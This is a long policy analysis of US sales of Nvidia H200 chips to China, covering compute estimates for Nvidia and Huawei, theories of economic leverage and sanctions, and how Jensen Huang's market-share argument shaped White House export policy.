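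ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference, or running finished models. Chinese buyers acquired nearly 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, but ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents counts them as only 224,000. For inference they may be equivalent to 1.5 million H100s or more, so the total probably understates China's inference capacity by over a million H100s.

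The H200 is strong in both respects, but its advantage over Huawei's chips is mainly in training. It has about twice the TPP of the Ascend 950DT but only a fifth more memory bandwidth. Epoch AI finds that the 950DT may even match Nvidia's B300, a top Blackwell chip, in memory bandwidth per dollar, assuming Huawei charges about $20,000 for it. Chinese officials also appear to think American chips help most in training. AsiaOne cites a July report by The Information that officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and wanted the companies to favor Chinese processors for inference.

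### How much Huawei can make

If SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, gave all its advanced capacity to Ascend, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year, by SemiAnalysis's estimate. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) keeps Huawei far below that. Epoch AI therefore built its estimate for 2026 from the sources of memory:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory that Chinese factories can supply in quantity.
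- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, which use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM.
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM, and 80,000 more with smuggled HBM.

This estimate is well above most forecasts from 2025. In June of that year the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire used 400,000 as his median and 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive case. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025. The memory shortage limited production less than many forecasters had expected, because Chinese companies had stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before the controls of December 2024, and smuggling added more. For 2026, Huawei also got around the shortage by giving half its chips slower memory.

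McGuire's comparison with Nvidia has proved more accurate than his median forecast. His aggressive case put Huawei at about 4 percent of Nvidia's computing output in 2026, and Epoch AI's estimate is slightly under 4 percent, or at most 6. The Institute for Progress expected only 1 to 2 percent of American production. Feith still used that estimate in his June 2026 testimony, which put Huawei's output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents. The top of that range converts by TPP to about 550,000 H100 equivalents, which now looks too low.

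Huawei may find it harder to make AI chips in 2027 than in 2026, because Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out this year. Epoch estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make just under a million H100 equivalents in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, production would reach 12 to 18 million in 2030, and 600,000 H200s would equal about two weeks of it. American chips therefore add most to China's supply in the next two or three years.

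The shortage also affects the size of China's data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei complex in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has 81,000 H100 equivalents of computing power, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. Epoch identifies which buildings are operating by looking for running cooling-tower fans in satellite images, then calculates computing power from the cooling capacity, company statements and the efficiency of the chips. Its November 2026 article, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, puts the site at about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents for Colossus 2.

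The Hong Kong stockpile would fill seven sites like Horinger, or half of Colossus 2. Its effect on Chinese AI depends partly on who gets the chips. AsiaOne reports that the United States has approved sales to ten Chinese companies. If they shared the stockpile equally, each would have 60,000 chips, fewer than it would take to match Horinger. So far several large internet companies have received about 10,000 each. A government that wanted a frontier model above all could instead give most of the chips to one or two developers.

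### The ratio between the two countries

In October 2025 the Institute for Progress examined a proposal to sell China the B30A, a Blackwell chip with about half the B300's performance at about half its price. It estimated that the United States would have 31 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China if no chips were exported, but less than four times as much if the B30A were sold. In its most aggressive scenario, China would have slightly more than the United States. The Trump administration decided against allowing B30A sales.

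The institute's December analysis of the H200 estimated the American advantage without exports or smuggling at 21 to 49 times. The range is wide because Blackwell chips, unlike H200s, can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is much faster than using 8-bit numbers. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce the advantage to between 1.3 and 4.0 times if American companies mostly used 8-bit numbers, and to between 2.1 and 6.7 times if they made full use of 4-bit numbers. The researchers assumed that China would spend as much on H200s as it would have spent on Blackwells, with up to $15 billion in subsidies, and would also smuggle in some Blackwells.

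An older chip can narrow the gap this much because a buyer can make up for weak chips by buying more of them. An eight-chip B300 server performs 36 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and an H200 server performs 16 quadrillion, so 2.25 H200 servers replace one B300 server. At the rental prices the institute used, they cost 23 percent more. They also need 2.25 times the networking equipment and about 1.5 times the power. If servers make up 71 percent of a cluster's cost, networking 19 percent and energy 10 percent, the relative cost is

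0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 = 1.45,

close to the premium of about 50 percent that the Institute for Progress reports. A government that cared about AI could pay that. With 4-bit arithmetic the B300 becomes about five times as cost-effective for training. Developers had barely begun to use it in December 2025, but with models such as DeepSeek's V4 now including 4-bit numbers, the H200 is probably further behind than the 50 percent premium suggests. It can still store 4-bit parameters and calculate with them at 8 bits, which saves memory bandwidth and gives it much of the benefit in inference.

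The assumption of unlimited sales is out of date. The January 2026 rule caps exports of a chip at half its American sales. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that cap at about 890,000 chips, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate of just under a million. McGuire had examined exports of three million H200s in 2026, which would provide more computing power than he thought China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. None of these volumes will reach China this year, because Beijing is withholding approval and Nvidia has stopped shipping.

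The calculation can be redone with Epoch AI's newer figures, in which Nvidia's 2026 output is about 23 million H100 equivalents and Huawei's is 0.88 million. If Nvidia's total includes s million H200s sold to China, the ratio of new compute is (23 − s) / (0.88 + s).

| H200s sold to China | Nvidia's remaining output for each unit of new Chinese compute |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| 600,000 | 15 |
| 890,000 | 12 |
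| 3 million | 5 |

This comparison leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and all other chipmakers, and it treats all of Nvidia's customers outside China as American. But it shows why each side can cite a figure that supports its case. The first 600,000 chips cut the ratio by about two fifths but narrow the absolute gap only from 22.1 to 20.9 million H100 equivalents. The ratio seems the better measure for training, where each doubling of compute tends to bring a similar improvement. The absolute gap better reflects the difference in how much AI work the two countries can do with finished models.

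### What the sales cost other buyers

Making chips for China can also reduce the computing power available to American companies. The H200 uses the same kind of HBM as Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, and both need advanced packaging, the process that joins processor and memory. An H200 contains six stacks of HBM and a B200 contains eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would supply 75,000 B200s. After the January rule, the Institute for Progress calculated that if the memory supply is fixed, each H200 sold to China deprives other buyers of 1.7 times the H200's processing performance.

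The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong contain enough memory for 450,000 B200s, or about a million H100 equivalents. In the worst case, then, selling them would give China 600,000 H100 equivalents and leave everyone else with about a million fewer. That case assumes that memory makers could not have expanded production and that Nvidia had enough packaging capacity for the extra B200s. Neither is likely to hold completely. But memory is scarce. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is reducing the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip because of rising costs and limited supply.

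The Hong Kong chips already exist, so keeping them out of China will not free their memory for use in B200s, although Nvidia could offer them to other customers. Future chips made for China would use memory that could go into B200s, and Congress has considered giving American buyers priority. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that shipments depend on packaging capacity that companies reserve long in advance, so even an order that Beijing later blocks can take up some of that capacity.

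### Replies to the arithmetic

Defenders of the sales can answer that the amounts are small compared with the growth in American computing capacity. The Hong Kong stockpile equals about ten days of Nvidia's output in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so comparisons quickly go out of date. *Washington weighs 75,000 chip cap as H200 saga twists again* (2026) reports that CNAS calculated early in 2026 that the permitted H200s, about 850,000, would have twice the capacity of the world's largest data center and nearly as much as all of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. By November, they would have had less capacity than Colossus 2. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute is also twice as high as CNAS's comparison implies.

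This is a good answer to the fear that the H200 would let China overtake the United States. It is less convincing about what China could do in absolute terms, because the same 600,000 chips would increase the compute physically inside the country by a third. In January, CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) called the permitted chips a significant step up from what China can get at home, which is still true for training.

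If a Chinese company buys an H200 instead of renting or smuggling an equivalent American chip, China's total does not change. If a third of the stockpile replaced such chips, the net gain would be 400,000 H100 equivalents. The size of this effect is hard to judge, partly because cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes. One person told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that by late October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. Because aging hardware normally gets cheaper, this increase suggests that renting and smuggling leave much of the demand unmet, so most legal H200s would probably add to China's total.

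Rented chips are also an imperfect substitute. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs, because of delays over long distances. Distance seems a minor obstacle, since a training run normally takes place inside one data center. China's limits on sending data abroad may matter more. The November rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies could make renting harder still. Brookings' *Ball game's over* argues that extending chip controls to third countries would do little except isolate American companies. If so, the rented chips will remain available, and the H200s will matter less.

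Better algorithms are another possible answer, since they reduce the compute that a given result requires. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes a series of compute-efficient open-weight models released by Chinese labs. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can at best slow Chinese efforts. But an efficient algorithm makes every chip more useful, including the ones China would buy, and American labs can adopt whatever Chinese labs publish. The country with more compute therefore still gets results earlier, while the country with fewer chips has to wait until better algorithms reduce the compute required to an amount it has.

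A rough formula gives the length of the wait. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h years, a country that increases its compute from C to C′ reaches that capability earlier by

h × log₂(C′ / C).

If h is one year, a figure chosen only for illustration, adding 600,000 H100 equivalents to the roughly 1.8 million already in China would bring the capability forward by about five months. The 200,000 that Beijing reportedly had in mind would bring it forward by less than two months, and three million would bring it forward by seventeen months. The formula leaves out the growth of China's own supply, which would shorten all of these gains. It also holds only if developers put the new chips to the same uses as the old ones. If they reserved the new chips for training, where the H200 is strongest, the gain could be larger.

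## Dependence as leverage in a later crisis

Some defenders of sales accept that the chips make China stronger, but argue that selling them also gives the United States leverage because it can stop sales in a crisis. RealClearMarkets' *Better for China To Be Reliant On Us Than Self-Sufficient* (2025) calls this a leash that Washington can tighten or relax by means that include export licenses, regulations and market access. CNAS (2023) published a similar argument three months after the first controls. It said that cutting China off immediately would give up long-term leverage over Chinese AI, and that the United States would do better to keep China dependent and deny access when necessary.

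Washington could use China's dependence on American chips in two ways. It could threaten a cutoff to obtain something, such as Chinese restraint toward Taiwan, and keep selling if China complies. This works only if China would rather comply than lose the chips. Or it could stop sales once a conflict has begun, without making demands, to weaken Chinese AI. For that to work, the loss of new chips must weaken China soon enough to affect the conflict.

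### Trade as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman studied how Nazi Germany had turned trade with its smaller neighbors into political influence. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), he distinguished two ways that trade gives a country power. Through the supply effect, the country becomes stronger because of the goods it imports. Through the influence effect, it gains power over its trading partners because it can interrupt the trade. This influence grows with how much a partner gains from the trade, and with the time and pain it would take to find someone else to trade with. Barry Eichengreen, in a column on interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect today in countries that stockpile rare earths and try to become self-sufficient in semiconductors.

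When the United States sells chips to China, the supply effect gives China more compute and the influence effect gives the United States leverage. China benefits as soon as a data center switches the chips on, while American leverage depends on whether China fears an interruption.

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why a few countries have so much of this influence. Networks of finance and communication tend to grow around hubs, since each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. A state that has legal authority over a hub, and institutions that can give the hub orders, can shut an adversary out. Farrell and Newman call this the chokepoint effect. One of their two main cases is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments.

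Advanced chips fit this description fairly well. Nvidia designs the leading ones, TSMC makes them, and BIS has authority over their export. CUDA also attracts users as a hub does, because each developer who uses it makes it more useful to the others. But a bank needs SWIFT for every payment, so being cut off affects it the same day, whereas a chip works for years after delivery. Farrell and Newman also point out that states stay locked into a network only while the benefits of staying outweigh the drawbacks, and that those afraid of becoming targets may try to isolate themselves from it.

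### Why threats between adversaries yield little

Economic damage alone does not predict whether a country gives in to sanctions. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) contrasts two cases. United Nations sanctions in 1990 cost Iraq about half its prewar national product, yet Iraq surrendered no Kuwaiti territory until it faced military force. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over new settlements in the occupied territories. The Israeli government that refused to stop building lost the next election, and its successor accepted the American terms.

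Drezner explains the difference by the expectation of future conflict. A country that expects many more disputes with the one threatening it has to worry that a concession now will weaken it in the next dispute, both materially and in reputation. Adversaries therefore threaten each other often and concede little. A simple inequality captures the idea. The target gives in only if

V + F < K,

where V is the value of what it must give up, F is what it expects to lose in later disputes because it gave in, and K is the cost of the cutoff. Suppose that V is 40 and K is 100, in invented units. An ally with an F of 10 gives in. A rival with an F of 80 refuses, although the cutoff would hurt it just as much. Over Taiwan, V is itself enormous for Beijing, so it is hard to imagine a chip cutoff costly enough to decide the matter. A threat would have a better chance with a small and specific demand.

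Drezner's theory predicts moderate concessions even between adversaries if a cutoff hurts the target far more than the country imposing it, and minor ones if the difference in harm is small. Statistical tests in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner 1998) strongly support this account. According to *The United States of Sanctions* (Drezner 2021), the most generous academic estimate is that sanctions lead to concessions between a third and half of the time.

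That record may make threats look weaker than they are. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) argues that a country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has a reason to concede before they begin, so most successes should come from the threat alone. If a threat to cut off China's chip supply worked, it might leave little public trace.

### What a cutoff takes from the buyer

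CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion from the think tank's 2023 article. It compares an AI chip to a generator, which its maker cannot control once it is running, unlike a utility company that controls the supply of electricity from day to day. How much this weakens the threat to cut off chip sales depends on how long chips last and how fast the buyer is adding more.

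Suppose a country buys the same number of American chips every year and each chip lasts five years. It then owns five years' worth of chips. A year after a cutoff, the oldest fifth has worn out without being replaced, so the country has 20 percent fewer chips than it would have had.

Now suppose that purchases double every year. Counting the latest year's purchases as 1, the stock on the day of the cutoff is

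1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 1.94.

With another year of sales it would have grown to 3.88. After a year without them it is 1.88, or 52 percent less. In general, if purchases grow by a factor g each year, the shortfall after k years is

(1 − g⁻ᵏ) / (1 − g⁻⁵).

| Time since cutoff | Level purchases: below what the stock would have been | Doubling purchases: below what the stock would have been | Doubling purchases: below the stock on the day of the cutoff |
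|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 16% | 1% |
| 1 year | 20% | 52% | 3% |
| 2 years | 40% | 77% | 10% |

The last two columns describe the same cutoff. A fast-growing buyer loses most of its planned growth but almost none of the compute it already had, so the models it was running on the day of the cutoff can still run two years later. A 52 percent shortfall is serious in a long competition to train the best models, but in a crisis that lasts weeks or a few months, the buyer still has nearly all the American compute it started with.

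The buyer can also reduce the shortfall by running each chip for a sixth year. If its purchases have been level, it then loses nothing in the first year after the cutoff, but if they have been doubling each year, the shortfall only falls from 52 to 50 percent. The buyer can also stock up if it sees the cutoff coming. To avoid any shortfall after a year, it would have to double its last year's purchases in the level case and triple them in the growing one. That would be expensive, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile. They also become outdated quickly, because the computing and memory performance of Nvidia's data-center chips has been growing fast (Del Sozzo 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). But Chinese companies did stockpile foreign memory before the controls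 of December 2024, and if Beijing starts the crisis, it can choose a date that leaves time to stock up.

These percentages apply only to American chips, and China has others. ChinaTalk estimates that there are about 1.8 million H100 equivalents inside the country. Suppose Huawei adds another 880,000 over the next year, its estimated output for 2026, and China was also expecting 600,000 H200s. If Washington cancels the H200s and no chips wear out, China ends the year with about 18 percent less compute than it had planned. That loss is large enough to delay projects, but it seems too small to make a government abandon something it considers vital.

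A cutoff also leaves China with the chips it has already bought. In the doubling example, half of these American chips wear out in about four years. Anyone who values the option of a wartime cutoff therefore has to weigh it against the compute that China keeps, which it would not have had without the sales.

Software is more like a utility than the chips are, because Nvidia keeps updating CUDA. A Chinese company that lost access to the updates would have more trouble running new kinds of models. The harm would be gradual, though, because the old version would keep working and engineers could write some of the missing kernels themselves.

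### China's leverage with rare earths

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for motors and weapons. Its power comes mostly from refining them. In 2025 it restricted their export, and in July Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the renewal of H20 sales "was linked to a rare earths magnet deal", according to Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025). The think tank ECIPE sees the episode as each side trading leverage. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, thinks China's controls scared Washington into a détente over technology.

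Defenders of chip leverage can partly claim the H20 ban as a success, since the United States got magnets for lifting it. This fits the view that small, specific demands are most likely to succeed. But the trade eased a Chinese restriction, so it returned the United States roughly to where it had been before the two sides began restricting each other. The United States also gave up a control that it had justified on security grounds.

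Cutting off rare earths is a faster threat than cutting off chips because factories use rare earths up. A motor plant with three months of magnets can run for three months and then has to stop. Over the same period, a buyer that had been purchasing American chips at a steady rate loses 5 percent of its stock. After a year without imports or substitutes, the plant is producing nothing and the chip buyer has lost a fifth of its American compute. The rare earth threat is faster only against production, since a car that already has its magnets keeps running, as does a data center that already has its chips.

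Inventories weaken this kind of leverage too. According to War on the Rocks, American defense stockpiles could sustain some manufacturing for several months, and the carmakers Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply for electric and hybrid vehicles. The article also calls China's chokepoint imprecise, because it depends on the scale of China's refining and a restriction affects far more buyers than the intended target. In August 2025 a disruption to shipments raised China's own benchmark price for an important magnet material by about 40 percent. Opening mines and refineries elsewhere takes years, and until then China can renew a threat to stop shipments every few months.

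### How threats teach self-reliance

The American cutoff of ZTE in 2018 succeeded in the short run. The Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE needed a constant supply of American components and suspended its main operations within weeks. It then agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and replace its leadership, and the department lifted the ban. The case met several of the conditions for success listed in lecture slides for MIT Seminar XXI, which include a well-defined demand and no "black knights" (other countries that step in to help the target). As a company protecting its business, ZTE also had less reason than a government to worry about how a concession would look in the next dispute.

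The longer-term effect was less welcome to Washington, because the ban appears to have led Beijing to seriously reconsider China's reliance on foreign chips, according to Farrell and Newman. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, predicted at the time that the ban would spur Chinese investment in components.

Huawei's case shows both effects on a larger scale. The United States restricted American sales to the company in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020. Until then TSMC had made Huawei's AI chips, including the Ascend 910 of 2019, according to the think tank ITIF (2025). Huawei moved production to SMIC, which makes the chips on an older process with Western equipment, according to Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. ITIF concludes that the controls have sped up China's efforts to close the gap. But six years after the cutoff, Huawei's output is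 only about 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, and Huawei got many of its dies from TSMC through a proxy company. The cutoff gave Huawei a reason to build its own supply but also made that supply much worse for years, because Huawei lost a manufacturing service it needed for every new chip, rather than machines it already owned.

It is hard to say how much of China's drive for self-reliance comes from American threats. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, China was already pursuing self-reliance and restricting foreign companies' access to its market as Chinese companies improved. Threats do seem to affect how urgently private companies go along with this policy. A company that prefers CUDA has a commercial reason to resist government pressure to buy Ascend chips, and a credible American threat weakens that reason. The threat alone raises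 the probability of a cutoff in the switching inequality for developers.

A careless remark may have had this effect in 2025. On July 15, Lutnick explained the return of H20 sales on CNBC. He said the United States wanted to sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack" (quoted in Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). He added that the H20 was only America's fourth-best chip. According to Quartz, he also said in the interview that China was "more than capable of building their own", so the aim was to stay one step ahead and keep China buying.

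The Financial Times reported in August that Chinese officials had found the remarks insulting. Engadget's summary of the report, *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, says the internet regulator, the state planning agency and the industry ministry then discouraged companies from buying the H20. *China scrutiny of Nvidia chips sparked by ’insulting’ remarks from US official* (2025) notes that the newspaper relied on people with knowledge of the regulators' action. Beijing may have wanted to discourage the purchases even without the remarks. Tom's Hardware observes that talk of addiction would remind many people in China of the 19th-century opium trade.

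Beijing had also raised a security objection before that report. On July 31 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that H20s could be tracked and turned off remotely, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). Whether or not the concern was sincere, it concerned a weakness in using chips as leverage. A remote off switch would let the United States disable chips that China already has, which is also why a Chinese buyer would not want chips with one.

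### What would make the threat credible

A threat to stop chip sales would be stronger if China could not replace the chips, which is an argument for selling China chips while blocking its access to the machines that make them. Hoover Institution (2023) called for "constrainment", a policy aimed at limiting Chinese self-sufficiency more than the flow of chips. Thompson went further in February 2025, proposing that China be free to buy Nvidia's best chips and that even Huawei be free to order from TSMC, while Washington closed the loopholes in its controls on chipmaking equipment.

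China's inability to make enough chips, which would give a later cutoff its force, is partly a reality today because a memory shortage limits Huawei's production. But the denial strategy relies on the same shortfall, since refusing to sell this year would also hurt China. Anyone who prefers to wait has to show that sales keep China from building up its own production in the meantime. Sales probably do little to prevent that buildup while Huawei can sell every chip it makes.

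The threat to cut off sales would also be stronger if chips lasted only a year or two, because the buyer would have to keep replacing them. Chip sales cannot be structured this way, but rentals of computing power can, because the owner can end access at once. Rapid improvement in new chips has a similar but weaker effect, because a buyer who is cut off can keep using old chips but falls behind competitors who can buy the latest ones.

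Washington would also have to be willing to lose the sales, and the case for selling makes that willingness less credible. ITIF argues that American chip companies need foreign markets to pay for their research, and cites a $5.5 billion financial hit to Nvidia from the H20 restrictions. The more American companies and their lobbyists insist that they cannot afford to lose China, the less reason Beijing has to believe a threat to stop selling. The July 2025 reversal gave Beijing another reason to doubt such a threat. Beijing has since refused many of the chips on offer, which leaves Washington with less trade to threaten.

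Finally, China would need to believe that the chips will keep coming if it complies. Otherwise it gains nothing by giving in and would do better to prepare for the cutoff. American policy makes that assurance hard to give. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former officials are concerned about exchanging national security decisions for trade concessions or revenue, and have pointed out that this could be seen as contradicting the past American practice of rejecting Chinese efforts to negotiate on such terms. China cannot earn relief from controls that are not negotiable, but negotiable controls give it a reason to create leverage of its own, as it did with rare earths. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a more believable promise, an agreement under which countries could regain access to advanced chips if others can verify their assurances.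 Such an agreement would have to survive changes of president and Congress, and the current bills would restrict sales whatever China does.

Thompson's argument about Taiwan avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't require Washington to carry out a threat. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a war there would probably destroy or halt its factories. If China depended on those chips, it would lose its supply by invading, which is the idea behind Taiwan's "silicon shield". A Lawfare article suggests that American controls may be weakening the shield by cutting China off from Taiwan's best chips. Thompson adds in Stratechery that a successful denial strategy could give China a reason to attack sooner, before American AI becomes militarily decisive.

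The durability of chips weakens this deterrent too, since China would keep the chips it had already bought. The United States would also lose its supply in such a war, and its AI companies depend on TSMC more than China's do.

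## How the dependence argument became White House policy

The argument that changed American policy in 2025 was more about market share than about leverage in a crisis. Jensen Huang argued that the United States would win the AI race if the rest of the world built on American technology, and in July President Trump signed an executive order with that aim. Officials used the same argument to defend selling weaker chips to China. But a policy of selling to friendly countries doesn't settle whether to sell to a rival, and the administration's AI strategy called for denying adversaries computing power.

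### Huang's figures for China

Huang began his public case by pointing to the customers Nvidia had lost in China. In May 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent four years earlier to 50 percent, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Nvidia loses 95% of the Chinese AI market!* (2025). On October 6, at an event held by the trading firm Citadel Securities, he said the share was zero, blamed American export controls and called the policy a "mistake", according to Caixin's *U.S. Export Ban Wipes Out Nvidia's China Market, CEO Says* (2025). Ma (2025) reports in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* that he could not imagine any policymaker thinking the policy was a good idea.

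The figures are Huang's own, and the zero can only refer to new, legal sales. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies get about two thirds of their available compute from chips they imported legally, smuggled in or rent abroad, and most of these chips are American. Within China alone, imported and smuggled chips provide about half of the compute.

Export controls also explain only part of the fall. American policy started the decline, but three months before Huang spoke, Washington had agreed to let H20 sales resume. By October, Beijing was helping to keep Nvidia's market share in China at zero. Huang still blamed Washington. He told the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, that conceding a market of China's size had "already largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*.

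### The argument with Patel

Huang had already argued more broadly in May 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls*, that chip controls put America's long-term position at risk along with Nvidia's. He made the argument much more fully in April 2026, in a long and sometimes heated conversation with Dwarkesh Patel.

He described AI as a "five-layer cake", with energy at the bottom and applications as the layer that matters most, and said the United States has to win every layer, including chips. In his view, China already has plenty of compute. It has abundant energy, half of the world's AI researchers and a huge industry that makes older chips, so it can compensate for weaker processors by linking more of them. He argued that withholding Nvidia's chips therefore prevents little and pushes Chinese developers to write for Huawei's hardware. China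 also contributes more open models than any other country. If its developers optimize those models for Huawei, they will run best on Huawei's chips in India, Africa and the Middle East too, and Nvidia will lose market share there.

Huang said the United States should always have the best chips first and the most of them, so he was not asking for unlimited sales. He mentioned Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, as a generation meant for America. As a warning, he cited the American telecommunications industry, which he said policy had driven out of most of the world.

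Patel asked why lock-in should work for chips when it had failed for other products. Tesla and Apple sold excellent cars and phones in China, but Chinese companies came to dominate both markets anyway. Huang replied that drivers can easily change brands, while computing platforms such as x86 and Arm, the two main families of ordinary processors, are very hard to replace. When Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its Claude models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, Huang said that such a change takes a lot of work. It does, but DeepSeek has been doing that work. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first. DeepSeek released V4 that same month, and the model ran well on both Huawei's software and CUDA from the first day, even though the H200 had been open to licensing since January.

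Patel and Huang disagreed most about how much additional compute matters. Their example was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public while companies fixed the thousands of serious software flaws it had found. Patel argued that America's lead in compute gives companies time to make such fixes, and that a million copies of an automated hacker are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, and that China had already passed the threshold that worried Patel.

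Even if Huang is right about the threshold, that only settles whether China can build such a model. More chips would still affect how soon China does so and how many copies it can run. When Patel asked how building on American technology would stop a Chinese cyberattack, Huang said there was "no guarantee either way". He proposed that American and Chinese researchers discuss what not to use AI for, which they could do whether or not Nvidia sells chips to China.

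Patel also saw a contradiction between Huang's claims that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips are better, and that China would do the same things without them. Huang replied that people without a better choice take the only one they have. This explains how Huawei could have a record year with inferior chips, but it doesn't show that Nvidia's sales are harmless, because a buyer who gets a better chip usually gets more compute. Pressed on that, Huang said, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He thought the benefit to American technology was worth it. This position is more defensible than the claim that the chips make no difference, but it holds only if the lock-in is strong.

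Some of his supporting claims are weak. When asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, he said "millions", but Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is under one million. He also said China's chips are essentially equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and that Blackwell is 50 times as good as Hopper. If the gap is anywhere near that large, Huawei will struggle to sell its chips to countries that can buy Blackwells, and those are the sales he was warning about.

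In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls Huang an unreliable narrator who is promoting his own business. Huang plainly has a commercial interest, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. He repeated its main point before the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026, listing as his first principle that America is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). By then the government had held much the same view for over a year.

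### From the Diffusion Rule to the Action Plan

The first change in policy mostly concerned countries other than China. In January 2025, its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and limited the number most countries could buy, with easier terms for close allies. Nvidia publicly opposed the rule, which also angered allies and partners, according to CNAS (2025). On May 13, two days before the rule was due to take effect, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement officials not to apply it. The Commerce Department promised a replacement, as Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes.

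The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the rule eighteen months later, in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It noted there that it had never enforced the rule.

The administration also announced large AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025. CNAS saw these deals and the end of the Diffusion Rule as early signs of a shift from restricting American AI abroad to promoting it.

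Huang met Trump in Washington in July 2025, shortly before Nvidia announced that H20 sales could resume. Technopolis News credits the two men with brokering the later H200 arrangement.

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. Trump signed three executive orders to accompany it, including one on "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack" (CSET, *Trump's Plan for AI*). That order commits the government to reducing other countries' dependence on adversaries' AI by "supporting the global deployment of United States-origin AI technologies" (Federal Register, 2025). In the White House announcement, Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of a world that continues to run on American technology.

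By this point Huang and the government were using nearly the same words. That doesn't prove he persuaded anyone, since the new administration had its own reasons to drop its predecessor's rule and also wanted rare earths from China. His influence is easier to see in the chip sales to China, because American cloud providers and model developers gain little when ByteDance buys an Nvidia chip, though they would gain from exports of a complete stack.

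### Market share as the measure of success

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that the policy's success should be measured by market share. He said the United States would have won if most of the world ran on American chips and models in a few years, and China would have if it ran on Huawei and DeepSeek. He applied the same reasoning to China's own market, and defended selling the H20 there as a way to keep Huawei from having that market to itself and using the scale to expand abroad.

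Market share is an attractive measure because it is easy to understand and gives American companies and their government the same goal, but it depends on which layer is counted. A Chinese model running on an Nvidia chip is a success for the United States in chips and a failure in models. Patel asked Huang to imagine that Chinese companies built the next Mythos on Nvidia hardware and found the flaws in American software first. Huang agreed that this would not be good, although it would leave the American share of the chip market intact.

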